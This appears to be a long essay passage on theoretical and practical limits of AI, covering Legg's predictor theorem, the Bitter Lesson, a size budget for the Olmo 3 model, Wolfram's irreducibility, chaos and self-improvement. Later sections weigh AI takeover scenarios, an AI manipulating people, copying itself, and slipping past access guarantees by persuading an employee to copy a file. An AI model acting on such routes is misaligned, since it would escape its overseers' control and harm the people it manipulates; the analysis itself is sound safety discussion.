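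Legg also shows that a predictor of about this length is enough. It runs every program of up to n bits in parallel and follows one whose output matches the digits seen so far. Some programs stop printing, and no general method can tell which, so the predictor stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that never stop printing. Before guessing digit k + 1, it waits until h programs have printed that many digits. Eventually only the programs that never stop printing get that far, and the predictor settles on a correct one. The predictor is long because it stores h, which takes about 1,021 bits for n = 1,000. The rest of the program adds only a constant number of bits.

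Legg then proves that mathematicians can't prove that such predictors work once n is large. The argument follows Chaitin's proof about Kolmogorov complexity. If a formal system could prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to a large complexity n, a short program could search for that proof and print the predictor. This is impossible because the predictor must itself have a complexity of about n bits. Legg states the result for any consistent system, though the argument requires that the system prove no false statements of this kind. He estimates that the limit begins at about n = 1,000.

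Legg concludes that the study of very general learning methods must at some point become mainly experimental, and he extends this to systems that learn from rewards. However, the incompleteness result rules out only proofs of one very strong guarantee. Someone could still find a predictor that meets the guarantee by chance, without a proof, or prove something weaker about it that is good enough for practical use.

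The larger gap between the theorem and practice is that the sequences that force predictors to be long are practically impossible to compute, as Legg proves. A single short predictor can learn every sequence whose first n digits some program can print in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. After seeing n digits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts the next digit using the first program whose output matches the digits seen. It can therefore learn to predict any data that a developer could gather from a process with ordinary running times.

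A short predictor that relies on search is too slow to be useful. After only 100 digits, it may need about 2²⁰² steps, or 6 × 10⁶⁰. Legg points out that when predictors also have a time limit, a sequence that contradicts each guess can again defeat them, because reversing a guess takes almost no computation. A fast predictor therefore fails on some sequence whose program is about as short and fast as the predictor itself. A short design can make up for missing knowledge by searching, but only if enough computing power is available.

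The problem is older than Legg's theorem. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting with a mixture of all programs, in which shorter ones count for more. Bloem's mixture of random networks is a practical relative of this method. Solomonoff's method has a short definition and learns any computable sequence, but no program can carry it out. We want a computable method that can learn every computable pattern, but no such method exists. Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces this conflict to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who pointed it out when criticising Rudolf Carnap's logic of induction.

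### The Bitter Lesson

Legg's bound covers only what a predictor contains before it sees any data, and excludes what it learns from the sequence. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) that nearly all of an AI's complexity should be learned. In his reading of seventy years of research, people kept building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while and then held them back, and they were overtaken by two methods that could use ever more computation, search and learning.

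Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat entries that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, using less of this knowledge and more computation. Sutton agrees with Allen and Greaves that minds are complex, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks the contents of minds are so "tremendously, irredeemably complex" that people should give up trying to write them down and build only the methods that can find them.

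Chess supports Sutton's argument less clearly than he suggests. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched an enormous number of positions, but it also judged them by about 8,000 features, and grandmasters prepared its openings. AlphaZero did without such help, but only twenty years later. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week that human design hadn't gone away. For example, image-recognition networks have a structure, designed by people, that treats a cat in one corner of an image like a cat in another.

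Sutton didn't measure the length of any design. Brooks's example, the rule that a network should apply the same small filter everywhere in an image, takes a few lines of code. A short design like this can still be important and hard to find.

### A description budget for a language model

Olmo 3 is a family of language models released in November 2025 by the Allen Institute for AI, which Paul Allen founded in 2014, three years after his article with Greaves. The institute released the training data and code as well as the weights, so one can estimate the length of each part. The largest model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on roughly six trillion tokens in its main training stage. The sizes below are round estimates.

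| Part | Where it comes from | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Engineers | Under 1 million bytes, if written plainly |
| Random seed | Chance | A few bytes |
| Training text | Mostly people writing for other purposes | 24 trillion bytes, or about 2 trillion compressed |
| Finished weights | Computed from the other three | 64 billion bytes |

The code estimate is based on a smaller model, GPT-2, which Andrej Karpathy's program llm.c trains with about 1,000 lines of C, or roughly 40,000 bytes. Most developers use the software library PyTorch, which by his count takes up 245 million bytes, but llm.c shows that the task itself needs very little of it. A newer model needs more code to support more features and divide the work among many processors, and a million bytes leaves plenty of room for that. The text figures assume four bytes per token before compression and roughly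 three bits after, which is what a good language model needs to encode a token. Each weight takes two bytes.

The code, seed and text together are a recipe for the weights. The recipe may not reproduce them exactly, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order each time and round them differently. Even a recipe that did would be more than thirty times as long as the weights, because it includes the text. The shortest known description of the finished model is therefore close in length to the list of weights.

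That list probably overstates what the model has learned. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. For 32 billion parameters, that is about 14 billion bytes, still more than 500 times the 25 million bytes that Kurzweil allows for the design of the brain. The training code is at most a twenty-fifth of his figure. It is fairer to compare a genome with the code than with what the model has learned, because the genome and the code both exist before any learning.

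If the system is the training program, present AI supports Kurzweil and Sutton, because engineers wrote a short design without needing a theory of cognition. Legg's theorem also applies to this system, since a training program that updates the model after each digit and then guesses the next one is a predictor in his sense. A sequence in which every digit differs from the model's guess would defeat it forever, and the program for that sequence would be hardly longer than the training code. An opponent with a copy of the model and the computing power to run it could produce such a sequence, but web pages and textbooks aren't written to contradict the model's guesses.

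If the system is the trained model, Allen and Greaves have a stronger case. The model has billions of individually adjusted parts, no one knows a much shorter description of it, and researchers who study its insides face something like the complexity brake. The old belief that a maker must be more complex than its product is wrong in either case. Forty thousand bytes of code can produce a network of billions of bytes, because the training text supplies most of the difference, as the tape does in von Neumann's machine. AlphaZero had no such text, so on any reading a short set of instructions is enough to produce its weights.

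Nobody yet knows how much of the text a capable model needs. Children have heard about 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while Olmo 3 was trained on tens of thousands of times as many. The comparison is rough, because children also see, touch and move things, and start with a genome that evolution has adjusted. But it suggests that the need for two trillion bytes comes from present training methods, and that a better learner could manage with a much shorter input.

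## Whether equivalence or irreducibility limits what AI can do

A capable AI can have a short design, but it still has to compute, and two of Wolfram's ideas about computation seem to limit what any AI could achieve. The first is that almost all complicated systems are computationally equivalent, which would mean that no AI can differ in kind from a person. The second is that much of the world is computationally irreducible, so even a far more intelligent system would be unable to predict what happens without working through every step. People also apply irreducibility to the AI itself and conclude that nobody can know in advance what it will do.

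### Universal computers and universal explainers

The argument from equivalence has three premises:

1. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation.
2. So can a computer with enough time and memory.
3. Whatever an AI thinks, it thinks by carrying out a computation.

The conclusion is that a person could, in principle, think anything an AI could think. The first premise is sound, because anyone who can follow an eight-entry table can run Rule 110, which is universal.

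Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, uses his principle of computational equivalence to argue that people aren't special, because it implies that brains are equivalent to many natural systems and even to simple programs. But he also says that an AI free to be any computational system could do far more than people can do or even think about.

The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), calls people universal explainers, meaning they can come to understand anything that has an explanation. An AI that could create explanations would be a universal explainer too, and he thinks there is no higher level. It might think faster or remember more, but people can make up that difference by using computers.

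Besides equivalence, Deutsch's argument requires that human thinking can produce every possible explanation. Equivalence doesn't establish this, because a universal computer can run any program, including a chess program that doesn't produce explanations. The success of science is evidence that human thinking can produce a great many explanations, but nobody has proved that it can produce them all.

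Saying that a system "can" do a computation also leaves out how long it would take. A language model with 32 billion weights, such as the largest Olmo 3, does about 64 billion additions and multiplications for each token. A person doing one per second by hand, without a break, would need about 2,000 years to produce one token. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern imagines an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years to use them. The ant could perhaps understand human civilisation, but no such ant will ever exist, and the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant.

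In Deutsch's view, people can leave the arithmetic to a computer and understand the explanation. That works only if the explanation is short enough to understand. In 2000 Wolfram found, by searching, a single axiom with six operations that is enough to derive all of elementary logic, and a theorem-proving program confirmed the result. A computer can check every step of such a proof, but Wolfram sees no realistic way to turn it into a narrative that people can follow. He returned to this problem in *Who Can Understand the Proof?* (January 2025).

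Equivalence also doesn't depend on what a system has learned. Wolfram points out that an untrained network with the same structure as ChatGPT can do the same raw computation, but the text it produces is meaningless to us. The two networks are still equivalent under the principle.

Test scores show how much this standard leaves out. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published these scores during 2026 in *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

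| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at the test's release | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, with the foundation's standard software | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, with software that uses OpenAI's own memory features | 99.9% |

Any of these models could in principle imitate a universal machine if it could write notes and read them back, so equivalence predicts no difference between them. Yet within six months the best score on comparable software rose from almost nothing to more than 60 per cent. The last two rows are for the same model on the same day and differ mainly in how its memory was handled. The scores show that systems can be equivalent in Wolfram's sense and still differ greatly in what they achieve. They don't show that any AI is beyond human understanding, since people solve the whole test.

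Deutsch could accept all of this, because he allows for differences in speed and memory. But then his conclusion offers little reassurance, because someone who would need a million years to find a computer's chess moves still loses every game to it.

### Irreducibility as a limit on foresight

Irreducibility is a more serious obstacle, because it concerns the amount of work and not just what is possible in principle. The argument against superintelligence goes like this:

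1. Many of the processes that matter in the world are irreducible.
2. Nobody can find the outcome of an irreducible process with much less work than running it.
3. So even a superintelligence has to simulate such a process step by step or wait for it to happen.
4. So greater intelligence brings little extra power to foresee or control events.

The first premise is plausible but unproved, because nobody has yet shown that even Rule 30 meets an exact definition of irreducibility. The second is true by definition. The third doesn't always hold, because a simulator may take the same steps much faster than nature does. Astronomers can compute a million years of planetary motion in far less time. Speed doesn't help with a process like the motion of every molecule in a storm, because no computer could follow them all. The fourth premise needs separate evidence, because a predictor may not need the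 exact outcome.

Wolfram states the argument most fully in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), where he answers the title's question "inevitably and firmly no". He expects AI to help science by finding pockets of reducibility, but he thinks there will always be more to discover outside them, which no AI can reach without doing the full computation.

Wolfram supported this with small experiments. In one, he trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton 64 cells wide, to predict the rest of a run from its first part. Its predictions were usually right where the pattern was simple, but only vaguely right where it was complicated. Another network was given the starting positions and velocities of three bodies that attract each other by gravity, and had to predict their whole paths at once. It also did well on simple paths and worse on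 complicated ones. Wolfram counts its failure on the complicated paths as further evidence that the three-body problem is irreducible.

The evidence is weak because this network, like those that Finzi and colleagues trained on automata, had more than enough computation to run the rule without any shortcut. But unlike their looped models, it had no way to find the rule and apply it repeatedly. An AI that can write and run programs avoids this problem because it can simulate the automaton or the three bodies directly. Wolfram himself recommends combining AI with programs in this way. He also says he won't be surprised if future engineering dramatically improves his results, and that this could conceivably change his overall conclusions.

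### Searching for proofs

Irreducibility can also affect a search. Wolfram's example is a puzzle in which a player tries to turn A into BABA by replacing any A with BBB and any BB with A. One solution is A, BBB, BA, BBBB, BAB, BBBBB, BABB, BBBBBB, BABBB, BABA. Finding a proof is a similar task, in which a player starts from axioms and uses rules of inference as moves to reach a theorem.

A network that wrote out whole solutions, as a language model writes text, often began well but then made illegal moves. Wolfram did better by training a network to estimate the distance between any two strings. At each step he chose the legal move that the network estimated would bring him closest to the target. This method reached BABA after exploring only some of the possible routes. But he thought irreducibility would make it "hard for AI to help too much" at the frontier of mathematics.

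AI had already done more than that by 2026. In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, Schneier (2026) sorts the year's results into two main groups: counterexamples to statements that mathematicians had been trying to prove, and applications of known techniques to problems where experts hadn't thought of using them. The most notable counterexample is to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when a set of polynomial equations can be reversed by other polynomials. It was quick to check but hard to find, and the AI seems to have found it by combining learned intuition with a great deal of computation.

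That is the method of Wolfram's string puzzle on a much larger scale. His description of how AI would help was therefore better than his forecast of how much. Both of Schneier's groups also fit his view that AI mostly extends what people have already done, since neither consists of new theories. Wolfram returned to the subject on 28 September 2026 with *What’s the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*

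### Electrons in a crystal

One version of the argument, which circulates on forums about AI risk, comes from computational chemistry. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in a crystal, the Schrödinger equation, but can't solve it exactly for most materials. With N electrons and K grid points along each of three dimensions, the solution has K³ᴺ values. Table salt has 28 electrons per pair of atoms, so a coarse grid of ten points per dimension gives 10⁸⁴ values for one pair, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

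Physicists use approximations instead. The running time of the most common one, density functional theory, typically grows as N³, where N is the number of electrons. A more accurate method, GW, grows as N⁴. Suppose that for 100 electrons density functional theory takes one minute and GW takes 100 minutes. For 1,000 electrons, density functional theory takes about 17 hours and GW takes about two years. In calculations that Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues published in 2006, even an advanced form of GW was off by several per cent for diamond's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons can't have.

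Many imagined AI takeovers involve designing new molecules or tiny machines that have to work the first time. If each stage depends on a prediction that no computer can make accurately enough, the plan may fail. The AI would have to experiment instead, which takes time and gives people a chance to notice.

This argument is good against plans that allow only one attempt but poor against AI in general, because laboratories can measure a band gap without solving any equation. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the wider point that results about computational difficulty concern general methods that work on every case. A particular case may have regularities that make it easy, or the AI may find a way to avoid the problem. When a reader suggested that all intelligence must eventually reduce to trial and error, another answered that machine learning already greatly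 reduces the number of experiments in drug research and materials science. It is an open question how many fewer trials a superintelligence would need, and the answer matters a great deal for slow or conspicuous experiments.

### Chaos

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base their limit on chaos, which restricts prediction even when computation is free. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If an error of size e doubles every d days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches E, the forecast lasts for

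d × log₂(E/e)

days. Halving the starting error adds only d days. With a doubling time of a day and a half, measurements ten times as accurate add about five days. The meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated a similar gain for day-to-day weather in 2019, and a much smaller one for thunderstorms.

Heninger and Johnson say weather simulations are useful up to about ten days ahead, after which historical averages do better. Perfect measurements would remove this limit, but quantum mechanics makes them impossible, and chaos can magnify atomic-scale uncertainty until it affects large objects. They grant that a superintelligence could still predict averages and other statistics of many chaotic systems. In harder cases, the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

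The argument from chaos has been applied to people. Single neurons and small groups of neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows whether the brain as a whole does. If chaos makes some human behaviour unpredictable, an AI would find it harder to keep precise, long-term control over anyone. Simulating a particular brain would also be harder, because a simplified model of each neuron might leave out details that later affect the brain's behaviour.

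A salesperson can manipulate a customer by watching her reactions and adjusting, without predicting everything she will say next month. Gwern quotes a remark attributed to von Neumann, that we will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in 1990 that small, well-timed pushes can keep some chaotic systems in a regular cycle they would otherwise soon leave. An AI could use this method to control such a system without predicting it far ahead, but it would need to measure the system frequently and be able to intervene.

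### Benthall on self-improvement

An AI might escape its limits by redesigning itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a system's intelligence I grows at a rate

dI/dt = O/R

where O is the effort that goes into improving it and R is its resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that recalcitrance might grow too, because easy improvements come first. If it also grows in proportion to intelligence, the growth rate settles at a constant, and there is no explosion.

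Benthall then asks how far a system could improve its predictions by changing only itself. He treats prediction as Bayesian inference, in which a system starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior) and revises it using data.

| What could improve | Benthall's limit |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | It can't be better than exact |
| Speed of the calculation | The hardware sets a maximum |
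| The prior | The system can't improve it by thought alone |
| The data | No fixed limit, but they have to come from outside |

A system can't learn facts about the world by rewriting its own code, which is consistent with the data processing inequality. It has to observe or experiment, and that may be slow.

The first two rows are less of an obstacle than they seem, because a maximum limits only systems near it. Exact inference over all programs of 100 bits would require considering 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, so practical systems must approximate and may have much room to improve. The equation has no units, so growth at a constant rate can also be fast. Benthall acknowledges that nothing confines an AI to its original hardware and data, and says his argument is not decisive.

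### Limits that bind every competitor

Arguments from chaos, irreducibility and computational difficulty show that no AI can be perfect. To show that AI will be weak, they also need to connect the limit to results in the world, and Gwern's essay is about that connection. It takes apart an argument that the technologist Ramez Naam and others have made from problems whose difficulty rises steeply with their size:

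| Premise | Gwern's reply |
|---|---|
| Most important problems are NP-hard or worse | The proofs concern exact answers to the worst cases, and people often need only a good answer to an ordinary case |
| So the best system solves only slightly larger problems than its rivals | Better code, specialised chips and more machines can multiply the size it can handle |
| Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards | In a competition, a small lead can win everything |
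| Slightly greater rewards matter little in the long run | Small advantages can accumulate |

The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, illustrates the first reply. It is NP-hard, but by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. Approximation can also work for irreducible systems. Coarse-graining shows that an automaton can be hard to predict cell by cell but easy to predict at a larger scale.

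Gwern illustrates the last two with chess ratings. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the best program in 2016 was rated about 3358. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94 per cent in each game against him. If we treat that as its chance of winning, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. Neither player can search the enormous number of possible games, but the program only needs to play better than Carlsen to beat him. Gwern quotes Aaronson's similar point that robots wouldn't need to solve every NP problem quickly to defeat humanity, only to have better imperfect methods than ours.

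Naam also argued that an AI's self-improvement would fade out. Suppose that designing a mind becomes four times as hard when its intelligence doubles. An AI twice as intelligent as its designers could then create one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as they are, which is about 70 per cent of its own level. Gwern objects that the AI could easily copy itself, which gives a mind at 100 per cent of its level. The advantage of copying doesn't depend on solving harder problems, since a trained program can run on as many computers as its owner can afford.

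The weakest part of Gwern's case is the claim that advantages accumulate, because this depends on how quickly one round follows another. An advantage of 1 per cent a year compounds to about 64 per cent over fifty years, while 1 per cent a day compounds to an almost 38-fold advantage in one year. Software can go through many rounds in a day, but a crop trial or a drug trial can't. Irreducibility and chaos therefore matter more when progress depends on real-world trials than when a computer can supply the result.

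### Weather forecasts and protein structures

AI now makes useful predictions about weather and protein folding with a small fraction of the enormous amount of computation needed to simulate these physical processes. Both appear in these arguments as examples of what AI can't do easily.

In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put a learned model, AIFS, into regular service alongside its physical simulation. The centre reported that AIFS was up to 20 per cent better on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In December 2025, the American weather agency NOAA also introduced a learned model. According to the agency, a 16-day forecast takes about 0.3 per cent of the computing power its physical model needs. The new model improved forecasts of tropical cyclones' tracks but was worse at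 forecasting their intensity.

These gains don't show that the atmosphere is reducible in detail. The physical models also divide the air into large boxes and approximate what happens inside them, so the comparison is between two approximations. Much of the saving in computation comes from reusing earlier work. The learned models trained on decades of past weather, which forecasting centres had reconstructed with the help of physical simulation, and they usually take their starting state from the same kind of system.

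The chaos limit looks firmer, but a 2025 study by Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim complicates it. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, until its forecasts matched what later happened. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. Nobody could make such a forecast in advance, because the adjustment uses the later weather. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to a different learned model, the improvement peaked at only 21 per cent, after four days, so part of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's errors. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that another learned model, Pangu-Weather, underestimates how fast very small errors grow. A model with that fault would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

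A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the task is to predict the shape it folds into. In 2011 Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues simulated the folding of twelve small proteins, none with more than 80 amino acids, and needed a supercomputer built for the purpose. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a much larger protein on an ordinary graphics processor, often within minutes. In the CASP prediction contest of 2020, its typical error was about one ten-millionth of a millimetre, roughly the size of an atom. Rongqing Yuan and colleagues, who assessed single proteins in the 2024 contest, reported in 2025 that for each target, at least one competitor had predicted the overall fold correctly.

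Wolfram wrote in 2024 that a network that predicts protein shapes probably matches pieces of a protein to pieces it has seen, but may also have found pockets of reducibility unknown to biologists. He noted that it did less well on complicated shapes and doubted that it would capture surprises in random sequences. He also thought it might succeed partly because people ask only for the right general shape. Even if all of this is true, the predictions are no less useful. Living things need proteins that fold reliably, so evolution has removed many of the hard cases.

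AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape, not how the protein moves. In 2025, Sarah Lewis and colleagues addressed part of this problem with BioEmu, a model that generates thousands of a protein's possible shapes per hour on one graphics processor. Its errors in predicting the relative stability of shapes are about 1 kilocalorie per mole, close to those of good experiments. They trained it on simulations covering a total of more than 200 milliseconds of molecular motion. Someone had to run those simulations first, as the third premise requires, but later users can benefit from them without repeating them.

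So in both cases, "little extra power" does not follow from "no complete shortcut". But neither case shows that every important process has a shortcut of this kind. Forecasters have decades of weather records and biologists had determined well over 100,000 protein structures, but nobody has a comparable record for a war or a new technology.

### Predicting what an AI will do

In his 2023 essay, Wolfram also applies irreducibility to the AI itself. He argues that no set of rules can guarantee that an AI will "never do anything bad" once its behaviour or that of its surroundings is irreducible. Looking inside the AI reveals a few steps, but not their eventual result. In his view, the only systematic way to avoid surprises is to make the system reducible, but then it can't use the full power of computation.

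Present language models may not be irreducible in the relevant sense. Wolfram says data pass through such a network only once for each token, which makes the computation shallow. Feeding the text back in can in principle make the system universal, but he suspected in 2023 that ChatGPT did almost no computation that deep in practice. Models that write long chains of reasoning or run programs have more room for irreducible behaviour.

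The number of possible situations is a bigger obstacle to testing a model than irreducibility is. If running the system is the only way to find out what it does, a developer can run a copy, but not in every situation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts only 20 tokens long, and the behavior of a model that uses tools also depends on what the tools return. There would be too many cases to check even if each answer took no work to predict.

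Random testing can still put an upper bound on how often a system is likely to fail. If 3,000 randomly chosen runs contain no failures, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. The bound applies to later use only if that use resembles the test. Even at a rate of one in 1,000, a million conversations would produce about 1,000 failures.

We can guarantee some things about a system without testing it. Under Rule 30, black spreads by at most one cell per step, so a cell 1,001 places from the first black cell will be white after 1,000 steps. Wolfram grants that an AI may have similarly predictable features.

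Computer scientists prove similar properties of software. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for whether any given program will behave in a certain way, but programmers can write a particular program so that a proof is possible. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification requires. The proof holds whatever software runs on top of seL4, including software whose results nobody could predict, so people can prove properties of one part of a system without making the whole system reducible.

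Proofs about neural networks are harder to get. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 internal units. They also showed that verifying such properties is NP-complete in general for networks of this type. Nobody has proved anything comparable about the behavior of a language model with billions of weights. Nor does anyone know how to define "never does anything bad" exactly, since it concerns the model's effects on people as well as its output.

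A more modest guarantee would cover what the AI can reach, such as which files it can open or which computers it can contact. It would be only as reliable as its description of the machine. Gwern gives many examples from computer security, where the American National Security Agency has obtained encrypted information without breaking the encryption. It has intercepted computers in the post to add hardware, tapped cables between data centres and used legal orders to get keys. A proof about an AI's software would likewise not protect against a route it didn't include, such as the AI persuading an employee to copy a file.
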